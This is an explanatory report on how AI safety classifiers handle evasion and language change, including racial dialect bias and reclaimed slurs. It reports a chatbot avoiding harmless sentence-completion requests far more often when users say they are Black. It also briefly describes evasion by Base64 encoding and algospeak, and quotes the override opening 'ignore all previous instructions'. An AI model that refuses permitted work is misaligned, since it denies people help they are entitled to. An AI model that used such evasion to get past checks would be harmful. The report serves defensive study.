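# Telling deliberate evasion apart from ordinary language change in AI safety classifiers

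## Safety classifiers and the ways language changes

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or harmful. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer AI chatbots run them on conversations, where they are usually called guardrails or moderation models. When a classifier labels text as harmful, the surrounding system blocks the text, hides it or passes it to a human reviewer.

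Developers train a safety classifier on text from a particular period and set of writers, but language keeps changing. Some of this is organic language change, in which new words and meanings spread for reasons unrelated to any filter. Some of it is evasion, in which people choose wording so that a filter will not recognise the meaning. Both produce text unlike the classifier's training examples, and the two can look identical. A moderator who mistakes slang for evasion silences people who did nothing wrong, and the opposite mistake lets the attack through. Even moderators who guess the motive correctly still have to judge whether the content is harmful, because people also disguise harmless content when they expect a filter to block it by mistake.

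### How a classifier reaches a decision

An input filter is a safety classifier that runs on the user's message before the AI system answers it. An output filter runs on the answer before the user sees it. Many products have both, and the two may look for different things. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial services including Lakera, which checks the user's message for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions and checks both sides of the conversation for harmful content. If a coded request gets past an input filter, the AI system may still give a plainly worded answer, which an output filter can catch.

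In either position, the classifier usually computes a score S for each text and compares it with a threshold τ. The system passes the text if S ≤ τ and withholds it otherwise (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*).

The simplest classifier is a word list, which flags any text containing a listed word. A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, and its score is an estimated probability of harm. In the newest approach, called policy-as-prompt, a large language model receives the rules as text with each message and returns a verdict. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard fall between these last two types because they are language models that developers have trained further for moderation alone.

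In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a word list, a trained classifier and three guard models on the same two sets of English test cases. One set contained 973 harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The other contained about 140 hateful statements without slurs, profanity or open insults. The word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless texts and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones, which is worse than random guessing. The trained classifier flagged 51.8% and missed 42.1%. The best-balanced guard, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, flagged 26.2% and missed 8.6%. Another guard, PolyGuard-Qwen, missed only 0.7% of the hateful statements but flagged 60.7% of the harmless texts, more than the word list did.

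Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, which sells safety systems, and the test uses the guard models outside their intended purpose of judging requests to chatbots. The test is still useful because it isolates harmless texts that share their vocabulary with hate speech. Even the newer systems make many of the word list's mistakes on these texts.

A written policy can help a lot when it fits the task. Le Jeune and colleagues collected 68 documented failures of real chatbots and wrote a corrected version of each conversation. GPT-4o, given a written list of ten hazards as instructions, caught 61 of the 68 failures and wrongly flagged 5 of the 68 corrected versions. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8 and wrongly flagged none. The comparison favors GPT-4o because the researchers had sorted the failures by the same ten hazards, and more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation,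 which general-purpose filters do not check for. A language model's verdicts can also depend on details of the prompt. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked language models to answer (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag", and then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed the model from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging, or the reverse.

### Error rates when harm is rare

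A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, P(flag | harmless). Its false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses, P(pass | harmful), and recall is one minus this rate. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. For example, the smallest Qwen3Guard model has three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. When Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag, the model flagged between 40% and 50% of the harmless look-alikes in ten of eleven languages. When they also counted "controversial", it flagged between 78% and 85% in those ten languages.

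Even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags wrong when harmful messages are rare. Suppose that people send 1,000,000 messages and that 1,000 of them are harmful. (This proportion is an assumption and will differ from one service to another.) A classifier with 95% recall flags 950 of the harmful messages and misses 50. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 messages. About 9% of the 10,940 flags are right.

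In general, if π is the share of harmful messages, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half of the flags to be right in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one harmless message in 1,050.

The share of texts that are harmful also affects which classifier a company should prefer. Hu compares moderators by their weighted error, (1 − π)f + πλm, where π is the share of harmful texts, f is the false positive rate, m is the false negative rate, and λ is the number of wrong flags that count as much as one missed harmful text. In Hu's tests, the language model OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless texts and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, OLMo has the lower weighted error unless one missed harmful text counts as much as about 190 wrong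 flags, even though it misses far more harmful texts. A gardening forum might reasonably give a missed text less weight than that, but a company screening for messages that help someone build a weapon plainly should not.

An average false positive rate also doesn't show whose messages are wrongly flagged. Suppose that one community, whose vocabulary was rare in the classifier's training data, writes 2% of the million messages, and that the classifier wrongly flags 3% of its harmless messages instead of 1%. The community then receives about 600 wrong flags instead of about 200, and its share of all wrong flags rises from 2% to nearly 6%. The rate for the whole service rises only from 1.00% to 1.04%, which an engineer watching the average could easily overlook.

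### How far guards differ

Published rates vary widely. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on texts based on rules from more than 150 policy documents of platforms, companies and regulators. (Their benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard-Qwen model.) They had language models with weak safeguards write texts that break each rule. Language models then rewrote these texts to keep the topic but make the intent acceptable, so the harmless half of the benchmark is deliberately difficult. The table gives average results for texts based on Reddit's rules. Its last column is recall divided by the false positive rate, which is the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a text is harmful.

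| Guard | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged (recall) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 45.8% | 45.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 5.3% | 48.0% | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 19.1% | 60.3% | 3.2 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 13.3% | 39.1% | 2.9 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 6.6% | 6.6 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 48.6% | 85.0% | 1.7 |
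| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 58.3% | 85.1% | 1.5 |

The small Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless and harmful texts equally often, so its flags carried no information on this material. Azure had a low rate of wrong flags because it flagged very few texts of any kind. No guard in the table comes near the ratio of 95 in the base-rate example above. On texts based on the rules of X, the two versions of Llama Guard 3 flagged 45.2% and 7.3% of the harmless texts, Bedrock flagged 8.7%, and Azure flagged 2.1%. None of these texts is a real post, so the figures do not estimate how often the guards err on actual Reddit or X traffic.

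False-positive rates are far lower on easier material. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that a new detector flagged 0.08% of queries from question sets on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, while a rival, Kelp, flagged 0.28%. Guards still differ widely in newer tests. Hu found that Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm, and *TRACE* (2026) describes widely different trade-offs among 18 guards.

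A false positive rate thus depends on both the guard and the text it is applied to, so the rate can change when the text changes, even if the guard does not.

### How vocabulary changes without a filter

Vocabulary was changing long before anyone filtered it. English slang for "very good", for example, has included "groovy", "rad" and "sick", and younger speakers tend to drop a word once their parents have learned it. "Sick" can confuse a classifier because its newer meaning is nearly the opposite of its older one, and both remain in use.

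Euphemisms gradually take on the unpleasantness of the things they name, and speakers replace them. "Toilet" once referred to washing and dressing, later became a delicate name for a room, and many Americans now say "bathroom" or "restroom" instead. Doctors adopted "retarded" as a clinical term for children with intellectual disabilities, schoolchildren turned it into an insult, and most English speakers now regard it as a slur.

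Groups also develop their own vocabulary to save time, mark membership or keep outsiders from understanding. Polari, a slang that many British gay men used in the mid-twentieth century, served partly to hide conversations from strangers and the police when sex between men was a crime. This report counts it as organic change because the concealment was from human listeners. A classifier with no previous exposure to Polari could not determine this history from the words alone.

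### Three kinds of shift

Machine learning has a compact notation for such changes. Let x be a text and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. The classifier learns from a sample of pairs (x, y), and later texts and their correct labels can differ from that sample in three ways.

The first is a change in p(x), or how often different texts occur. This can happen when a new slang word spreads or a platform opens in another country. The correct label for each text may stay the same, but the classifier now has to label many texts of kinds that were rare in its training data.

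A change in p(y) means that harmful messages have become more or less common. Suppose that an organised harassment campaign raises the number of harmful messages in the earlier example from 1,000 to 5,000 per million, while the language used within harmful and harmless messages stays the same. The classifier still has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but the share of its flags that are correct rises from 9% to about 32%.

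A change in p(y|x) alters the correct label of a given text. A sentence that calls a child "retarded" might have been a neutral line in a medical file in 1950, and the same sentence in a school forum today is probably abuse. A new platform rule can have the same effect overnight. The phrase "concept drift" often covers all three kinds of change, and in its strict sense means only this one. (When the cause is people's reaction to the deployed classifier, the term is adversarial drift.)

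Evasion mostly produces new texts with an old meaning. If someone encodes a harmful request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, the correct label for the encoded text was "harmful" before anyone sent it, but the classifier had not been trained to recognize it. This is a shift in p(x), the distribution of input texts. Organic change also produces new texts, but it can change the correct label of an old text too. New texts call for new labelled examples. When the correct label of an old text has changed, some existing training labels have become wrong, and adding data without correcting them leaves the training set with contradictory labels.

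However, the reason people change their wording is only loosely related to the kind of shift that results. A drug seller who writes "snow" for cocaine gives an ordinary word a new and harmful use, so evasion can also change p(y|x). A new word of praise among teenagers shifts p(x) just as an invented code does. Measuring which distribution has moved is therefore not enough to determine why people changed their wording.

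### Evasion and harm as separate questions

Whether a writer was avoiding a filter and whether the content is harmful are independent questions, and their answers combine in four ways.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Not evasive** | A programmer asks how to "kill" a frozen computer process | Someone writes in plain words that disabled children should be kept out of public schools |
| **Evasive** | A bereaved person writes "unalive" in a post about suicide, expecting a filter to hide the usual word | Someone encodes a request for bomb-making instructions in Base64 |

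The bereaved writer's evasion is benign. The substitute word is part of algospeak, the vocabulary that platform users have developed to avoid automated moderation. A rule against evasion would penalize both this writer and the bomb-maker. To target harm instead, the rule would need to distinguish them by what they say.

Some texts are hard to classify as either deliberate evasion or ordinary language change. *TWGuard* (2026) examines an existing guard that flagged only 2.6% of safe Taiwanese texts but missed 43.6% of unsafe ones. About 69% of the misses used a mock-gossip question, a format common in Taiwanese internet slang. The paper describes the format both as part of local online culture and as a way to soften harassment or avoid detection. Both descriptions may be right, for different writers or even for the same one. The content in this sample was harmful either way, so a moderator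 could have acted on it without first determining the writer's motive.

Perplexity filters avoid this difficulty by, in effect, treating unfamiliar wording as suspicious. They reject a prompt when a language model assigns its wording a low probability. In the notation above, they set a threshold on p(x), although the case for blocking a text depends on p(y|x). *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that such a filter was right on 88% of harmless prompts, compared with 98% for Llama Guard. If those rates carried over to the 999,000 harmless messages in the earlier example, the perplexity filter would wrongly flag about 120,000 of them and Llama Guard about 20,000. The prompts in that test were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. The filter would probably wrongly flag a larger share of messages from speakers whose everyday wording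 is rare in the training data.

Filters that look for the surface features of an attack make similar mistakes. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model give answers it is trained to refuse, and many jailbreaks assign the model a role to play. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested four detectors of image-and-text jailbreaks on 218 harmless role-play prompts, and the detectors flagged between 6.9% and 34.0% of them. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its own guard reacts to openings such as "ignore all previous instructions" even if the request that follows is harmless. Such an opening is some evidence that the user wants to get around a restriction, but weaker evidence of what the user wants to do after that.

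Treating unfamiliar language as suspicious also doesn't help a classifier catch harm expressed in familiar words. The statement about disabled children in the table paraphrases one of Hu's test items. It contains no slur or unusual word, and OLMo-2-7B did not flag it. The model had a low rate of wrong flags because it answered "safe" to most things, so it does little to protect these children.

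## African American English and toxicity classifiers

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, though few use it in every setting. Its grammar marks distinctions that standard American English lacks. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, give the example "I be at the office by 7:30", which means the speaker is usually there by then. AAE speakers also use some words casually that other Americans hear as swearing. In "I saw his ass yesterday", for instance, "his ass" means "him". The linguist Arthur Spears discussed such phrases in 1998, eight years before Twitter launched, so nobody can have invented them to get past its filters.

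Toxicity classifiers are safety classifiers that look for rude, abusive or hateful language, and they have flagged African American English far more often than other English. Perspective, a widely used service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported these scores and also measured how far the problem extended beyond a few phrases.

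### Measuring the disparity

Sap and colleagues began with two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Davidson and colleagues published the first in 2017. It had 24,783 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. Founta and colleagues published the second in 2018. It had about 100,000 tweets, each labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

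Twitter accounts do not usually state the user's race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with location data. The model combines the locations with census figures on race to learn which words are typical of Black and of white neighbourhoods. For a new tweet, it returns a probability that the language is AAE and a probability that it is "white-aligned".

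In the 2017 data, the probability that a text was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech", so those annotators were treating AAE as rude rather than hateful. In the 2018 data, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection. They compared each network's errors on tweets held back from training, and they also ran the networks on two large collections of ordinary tweets. One had 56 million tweets, which they sorted by estimated dialect. The other had 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey.

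| Measure | AAE tweets or Black authors | White-aligned tweets or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the label "offensive" that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets without the label "abusive" that the classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive", by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% |
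| Average probability of "offensive", by reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by reported race | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The paper's best-known finding, that AAE tweets were about twice as likely to be labelled offensive or abusive, comes from the middle two rows. The ratio is lower, about 1.5, when the comparison uses Twitter users' self-reported race instead of dialect. A drop of roughly this size is what one would expect if dialect is the cause, since many Black Americans write many of their tweets in standard English.

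The classifier trained on the 2017 data was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%) because of how the tweets were labeled. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) found that 98% of the AAE tweets in that collection had one of the two toxic labels, compared with 80% of the others. A program that flagged every AAE tweet would therefore be 98% accurate on them. This makes it misleading to use accuracy by dialect to judge how well the classifier serves AAE speakers.

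This imbalance also leaves very few harmless AAE tweets for measuring false positives. In the test set that Halevy and colleagues drew from the 2017 data, only about 13 of 502 AAE tweets were labeled non-toxic. The 46.3% in the table is probably also based on a small number of tweets, so its exact value deserves little weight. The results on millions of ordinary tweets are better evidence that a disparity exists.

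Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found similar disparities with a much simpler method. For each of five collections, including the two above, they trained a classifier that used counts of words and short phrases. They compared the classifiers' output on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the 2017 data classified 17.3% of the AAE users' tweets as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the other users' tweets. The one trained on the 2018 data classified 17.8% of the AAE users' tweets as abusive, compared with 8.0% of the others. The gap was smaller for a third collection, labelled for harassment, at 3.2% to 2.3%. "Racism" in one of the collections was the only class assigned less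 often to the AAE users' tweets, and both rates were below half a percent.

The 2018 classifier also marked AAE users' tweets as spam nearly twice as often (2.8% against 1.5%). Swearing is an unlikely reason to mark a tweet as spam, so the classifier may have learned to associate other features of the dialect with spam.

### From an annotator's judgement to a flag

The bias starts with how tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. Abuse is rare in a random sample, so researchers usually search for tweets containing words that suggest abuse. The 2017 collection began with a search for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returned many AAE tweets, most of which contained the words that outsiders find offensive.

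A crowdworker then reads the tweet and judges whether it is offensive. The worker usually does not know who wrote it, who was meant to read it or how the two people talk to each other. Some workers may not know the dialect at all. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of the annotators of the 2018 collection were in Venezuela. The researchers combine several judgements into one label, which they then treat as the correct answer.

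During training, the classifier learns which words predict that label. Sap and colleagues used the 2018 data to train a simple model that gives every word a weight. Two forms of the n-word, ending in "-a" and "-as", had the largest weights for "hateful". Many AAE speakers use this reclaimed slur much as others use "guy" or "guys". The model gives a high score to any later tweet containing either form, regardless of its author or topic.

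To test the part annotators play in this process, Sap and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each of 1,351 tweets. A control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. Workers in the control group judged that AAE tweets could be offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race. Workers in the control group said they were offended themselves 26.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% of the time among those who saw the likely race. The rate among those who saw the dialect was 23.2%, which was not a statistically significant change from the control group.

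The instructions for both informed groups explained, with examples, that certain words are harmless when Black speakers use them. This weakens the experiment, because some workers may just have followed the hint and others, as the paper acknowledges, may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so the results also do not show how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets. Still, workers labelled the same text differently depending on what they knew about its author, and a classifier trained on the control group's labels would learn the harsher ones.

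Retraining on newer tweets does not solve this if annotators label them in the same way. As before, let y be the correct label of a text x, and let ỹ be the label that annotators give it. The classifier learns to estimate P(ỹ = harmful | x). More data makes this estimate more precise but does not change the difference between P(ỹ = harmful | x) and P(y = harmful | x). Suppose annotators mark 40% of harmless tweets with a certain phrase as offensive. A classifier will learn a rate of roughly 40% from 100 such tweets and very close to 40% from 100,000. New data would help with recent slang that was rare in the old data, but AAE was already plentiful in the 2017 collection.

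Halevy and colleagues merged four collections into a larger dataset of 134,457 tweets, in which 94% of AAE tweets had a toxic label, compared with 36% of other tweets. A classifier built on the language model BERT wrongly flagged 30.0% of non-toxic AAE tweets in the merged test set. The same type of classifier, trained and tested on the 2018 collection alone, wrongly flagged 22.9%. Merging did not fix the problem, but this is only weak evidence that it made the problem worse, because the two test sets are small and contain different tweets.

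Hiring different annotators may not be enough either. One of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined was labeled by feminist and anti-racism activists chosen for their expertise. The classifier trained on it still labeled AAE users' tweets as sexist about twice as often as other users' tweets (2.3% against 1.2%).

### Word choice and grammar

Much of the disparity comes from particular words. Harris and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 collections and ran them on 50,000 tweets that the dialect model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. They then took about 6,000 of these tweets that contained swear words and used a program to replace each swear word with a milder synonym.

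| Label | All AAE tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 data) | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (2017 data) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (2018 data) | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (2018 data) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The replacement removed most of the "hateful" labels but left nearly two-thirds of the tweets with the label "offensive". Some of this remainder comes from the method. When the researchers checked 50 rewritten tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But both classifiers also flagged "Brittany dry butt" just as they had flagged the original with "ass", and there the substitution had worked as intended. (The tweet is an insult, if a mild one, so the flag may not even be wrong.)

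Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases for four kinds of AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" in the office example, and examined the tweets that contained them. For each of the three kinds found in more than a thousand tweets, the 2017 classifier labeled between 27.9% and 28.7% of the tweets offensive, almost exactly the rate for the whole set.

The comparison included only tweets that were very likely to be AAE, so it compared AAE tweets containing a listed phrase with AAE tweets in general. If the dialect's grammar raised the scores of all these tweets by a similar amount, the comparison would not detect it. A better test would pair each sentence with a standard English equivalent that differs only in grammar, which Harris and colleagues name as future work.

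Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that shared a keyword. For tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word, the gaps between the two groups of users mostly shrank. The 2017 classifier labeled 57.8% of the AAE users' tweets hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the others. This is weak evidence that the classifier was sensitive to context, although it labeled nearly every tweet with the word either "hate speech" or "offensive". For tweets with the word "bitch", the 2018 classifier labeled 7.4% of the AAE users' tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the others. A single word therefore cannot account for the whole disparity, though the tweets may have differed in other words too.

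### Attempts to reduce the bias

Sap and colleagues found that telling annotators about the dialect changed their labels, but they did not train a classifier on the new labels, so their experiment does not show how many wrong flags the method would prevent. The method also requires relabeling the data, and other researchers have looked for ways to use existing labels.

Halevy and colleagues added a specialised classifier for AAE. In their system, a general classifier first screens every tweet. If it flags the tweet, the dialect model estimates whether the text is AAE, and if so, the specialised classifier makes the final decision. The researchers trained the specialised classifier first on a large set of unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would model the dialect better, and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled collections.

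On the 2018 data, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy. But the test set contained only about 17 non-toxic AAE tweets, so this means roughly one fewer tweet was wrongly flagged, averaged over ten training runs. On the merged data the rate fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, and the system still flagged AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as others. The specialised classifier was trained on the same biased labels as the general one, which probably limited the improvement.

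The researchers also tested a method that penalises a model during training when its scores differ between dialects. On the 2018 data, this lowered the false positive rate for AAE to 8.2%, but the model missed 53% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 82%.

Routing tweets by dialect can also be abused. In one error that Halevy and colleagues list, the general classifier caught a hateful tweet about Haitians, but the dialect model mistook it for AAE and the specialised classifier let it through. Another error involved a tweet about Muslim divorce law in India that used heavy abbreviations such as "2fgt dis". The researchers suggest that its author may have spelled it this way to avoid moderation, though Twitter's character limit seems at least as likely a reason. In either case, the dialect model mistook unusual spelling for a dialect, and a person who discovered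 this could exploit it.

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained one model on several tasks at once. A shared part of the model turns a text into numbers, and a separate part for each task uses those numbers to answer a question, such as whether the text is AAE. They hoped that a model that can recognise the dialect would be less likely to mistake it for offensiveness.

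A model trained only to detect offensiveness wrongly flagged 37.2% of the non-offensive AAE posts and 19.0% of the other non-offensive posts. Training it to predict dialect as well lowered the AAE rate only slightly, to 35.4%. A model that learned offensiveness together with four related questions, such as whether the offence was intentional and whether the post targeted a group, did better, at 33.1%, but adding dialect to this model raised the rate to 35.3%. No version came close to removing the gap between AAE and other posts.

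### Inferred dialect and disputed labels

All of these studies depend to some extent on software that predicts dialect, and the predictions are often wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of AAE and other tweets, the dialect classifier of Spliethöver and colleagues recognised 74% of the AAE tweets and wrongly marked 19% of the others as AAE. Only about 2% of tweets in the collection that the test tweets came from are AAE, and at that proportion, about 7% of the tweets that the classifier marks as AAE would be AAE.

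Random errors of this kind mix the two groups together and usually make a gap look smaller than it is. A more serious possibility is that the dialect model relies partly on swear words to identify AAE. It would then select the AAE tweets most likely to be flagged, making the gap look too large. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. In reply, Sap and colleagues recomputed the correlations while leaving out tweets with each word in turn, and nearly all the correlations persisted. The exception was the correlation for "hateful" in the 2018 data, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing forms of the n-word. They also found a gap when they used tweet authors' self-reported race, which requires no guess about dialect.

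The effect looks weaker in everyday use, at least for Perspective. In the two labelled collections, the correlation between AAE and Perspective's toxicity score was 0.31 and 0.45. In random samples of tweets, it was 0.06 by dialect and 0.04 by reported race. The labelled collections contain far more of the words that raise the toxicity score, so they exaggerate how often an AAE speaker would encounter the problem.

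A higher flag rate for AAE tweets is not an error if those tweets really are more abusive, and Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The false positive rates in the first two rows of their table do not need this assumption, because they count only tweets that annotators left out of the class. Labels biased against AAE would make its false positive rates too low, because when annotators wrongly call a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct.

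Halevy and colleagues reread 17 AAE tweets that their system had supposedly misclassified and judged that six of them had been mislabelled. For instance, annotators had labelled a tweet about growing up in the ghetto eating cottage cheese with a little salt and pepper as toxic. The researchers' own judgments could also be wrong, but it is hard to see how that tweet would hurt anyone.

Part of the disagreement concerns what "offensive" means. Harris and colleagues note that the 2017 definition covers any text with profanity, harmful or not. An annotator who marks "his ass" as offensive has arguably followed that definition. A platform harms the speaker when it treats the label as a reason to remove the post. Developers who want to detect harmful posts would do better to ask annotators whether a post is harmful.

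Even annotators who know AAE well cannot settle every case from the text. Waseem and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers should never treat the "-a" form of the n-word as offensive, because AAE speakers use it widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that a classifier should not penalise those speakers, but ask what should happen when a white user directs the word at a Black user. That user's message can be identical to one from an AAE speaker, and a classifier that is given only the text has to label both the same way.

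### Commercial services and language models

The classifiers in these studies were research models, most of them small by current standards. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw in 2024. They sent more than five million queries, drawn from four existing collections of hateful and harmless text. On a collection of short posts called HateXplain, the services flagged between 41.1% (OpenAI) and 76.8% (Google) of the harmless texts. On longer comments from news sites, they flagged between 3.3% (Jigsaw's Perspective) and 58.4% (Google) of the harmless texts.

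The audit did not test AAE separately. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by apparent cause. The share they attributed to dialect ranged from 1% for Google to 7% for Amazon and OpenAI. Neutral sentences that mention a group, such as gay people or Muslims, accounted for 6% to 27% of each service's false positives in the sample. The "-a" form of the n-word was among the five word groups that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain.

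These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not measure how often a service flags harmless AAE. If AAE makes up 1% of the harmless texts, a 7% share of the errors would mean that the services flag it at seven times the average rate. The audit probably undercounts dialect errors, because Hartmann and colleagues identified false positives by comparing the services' output with the collections' existing labels. Flagging a harmless AAE post that annotators had wrongly labeled hateful would therefore count as correct. Measuring the rate directly requires harmless posts by Black writers who use AAE, labeled by people who know the dialect. Harris and colleagues called for such a collection in 2022.

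People now also write AAE to chatbots, which can refuse to answer even when no separate filter has flagged the message. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether a chatbot reacts to a user's dialect or to their statement about race. They asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others left out the statement and gave the instruction in AAE, with phrases like "I'ma need some help wif this". Control requests also left out the statement but used standard English.

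Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 of about 13,200 requests, but only 38 of these were outright refusals. The other replies avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 requests per version, Gemma avoided the task in 630 (roughly 29%) when the user claimed to be Black, 116 (roughly 5%) when the instruction was in AAE and 95 (roughly 4%) in the control version.

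Haq and Saldías describe the low rate for AAE as a "dialect jailbreak", because users who sounded Black received more answers than users who said they were Black. The phrase is misleading because completing a sentence from Wikipedia is not a harmful request, and AAE did slightly worse than standard English with no stated identity. Asking for the full prompt may also have been a response to the incomplete sentence rather than a sign of caution. The experiment does show that a statement about race changed Gemma's behaviour much more than a single AAE sentence did. That sentence was written with help from a language model, so the result may not apply to people who write AAE throughout a conversation.

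Toxicity filters can also affect what a language model learns, because developers commonly use them to select its training text from the web. According to Haq and Saldías, Deas and colleagues found that these filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Haq and Saldías also cite work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training to teach it which kind to produce. These reward models often preferred mainstream English to AAE and were on average 4% less accurate on AAE texts.

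A guard model built on such a language model may have had very little AAE in its training text before developers train it to moderate. If the toxicity filter for that text learned from labels like those of 2017, the annotators' judgements could have made AAE rarer in the text and so harder for the guard to interpret. Replacing every label in the moderation data might not fix this.

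## Reclaimed slurs under moderation by language models

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves with a friendly or proud meaning. Following the philosopher Robin Jeshion, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues distinguish two kinds in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members use the word to express camaraderie, but it remains an unacceptable name for the group, as the n-word does.

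Reclaiming a slur is ordinary language change, but reclaimed slurs are harder for a classifier than most slang because some people still use them with the hostile meaning. Suppose that friends write 80% of the posts with a certain wording and harassers write the other 20%. Given only the text, a classifier can do no better than assign each of these posts a 0.2 probability of harm, however much training data it has. A threshold below 0.2 then flags all the friends' posts along with the harassers', and a higher threshold misses all the harassment.

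### How far community members agree

One way to get better labels is to ask people from the targeted group. Chance and colleagues did this for the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). They gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate-speech collections, and chose 100 texts for each word. Six annotators labelled the n-word texts, six the f-word texts and nine the b-word texts. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for AI researchers, so the annotators were not typical members of their communities.

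Annotators first had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and label its use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. In a separate question, they were told to assume nothing about the author and judge whether the use was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author was a group member, and again if the author was an outsider.

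The table gives the annotators' agreement on the first question, with both kinds of reclamation counted as one answer. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The other columns cover Perspective, the toxicity service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They show the average difference between its "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported.

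| Slur | Annotators' agreement on reclamation | Perspective's gap, author in the group | Perspective's gap, author outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

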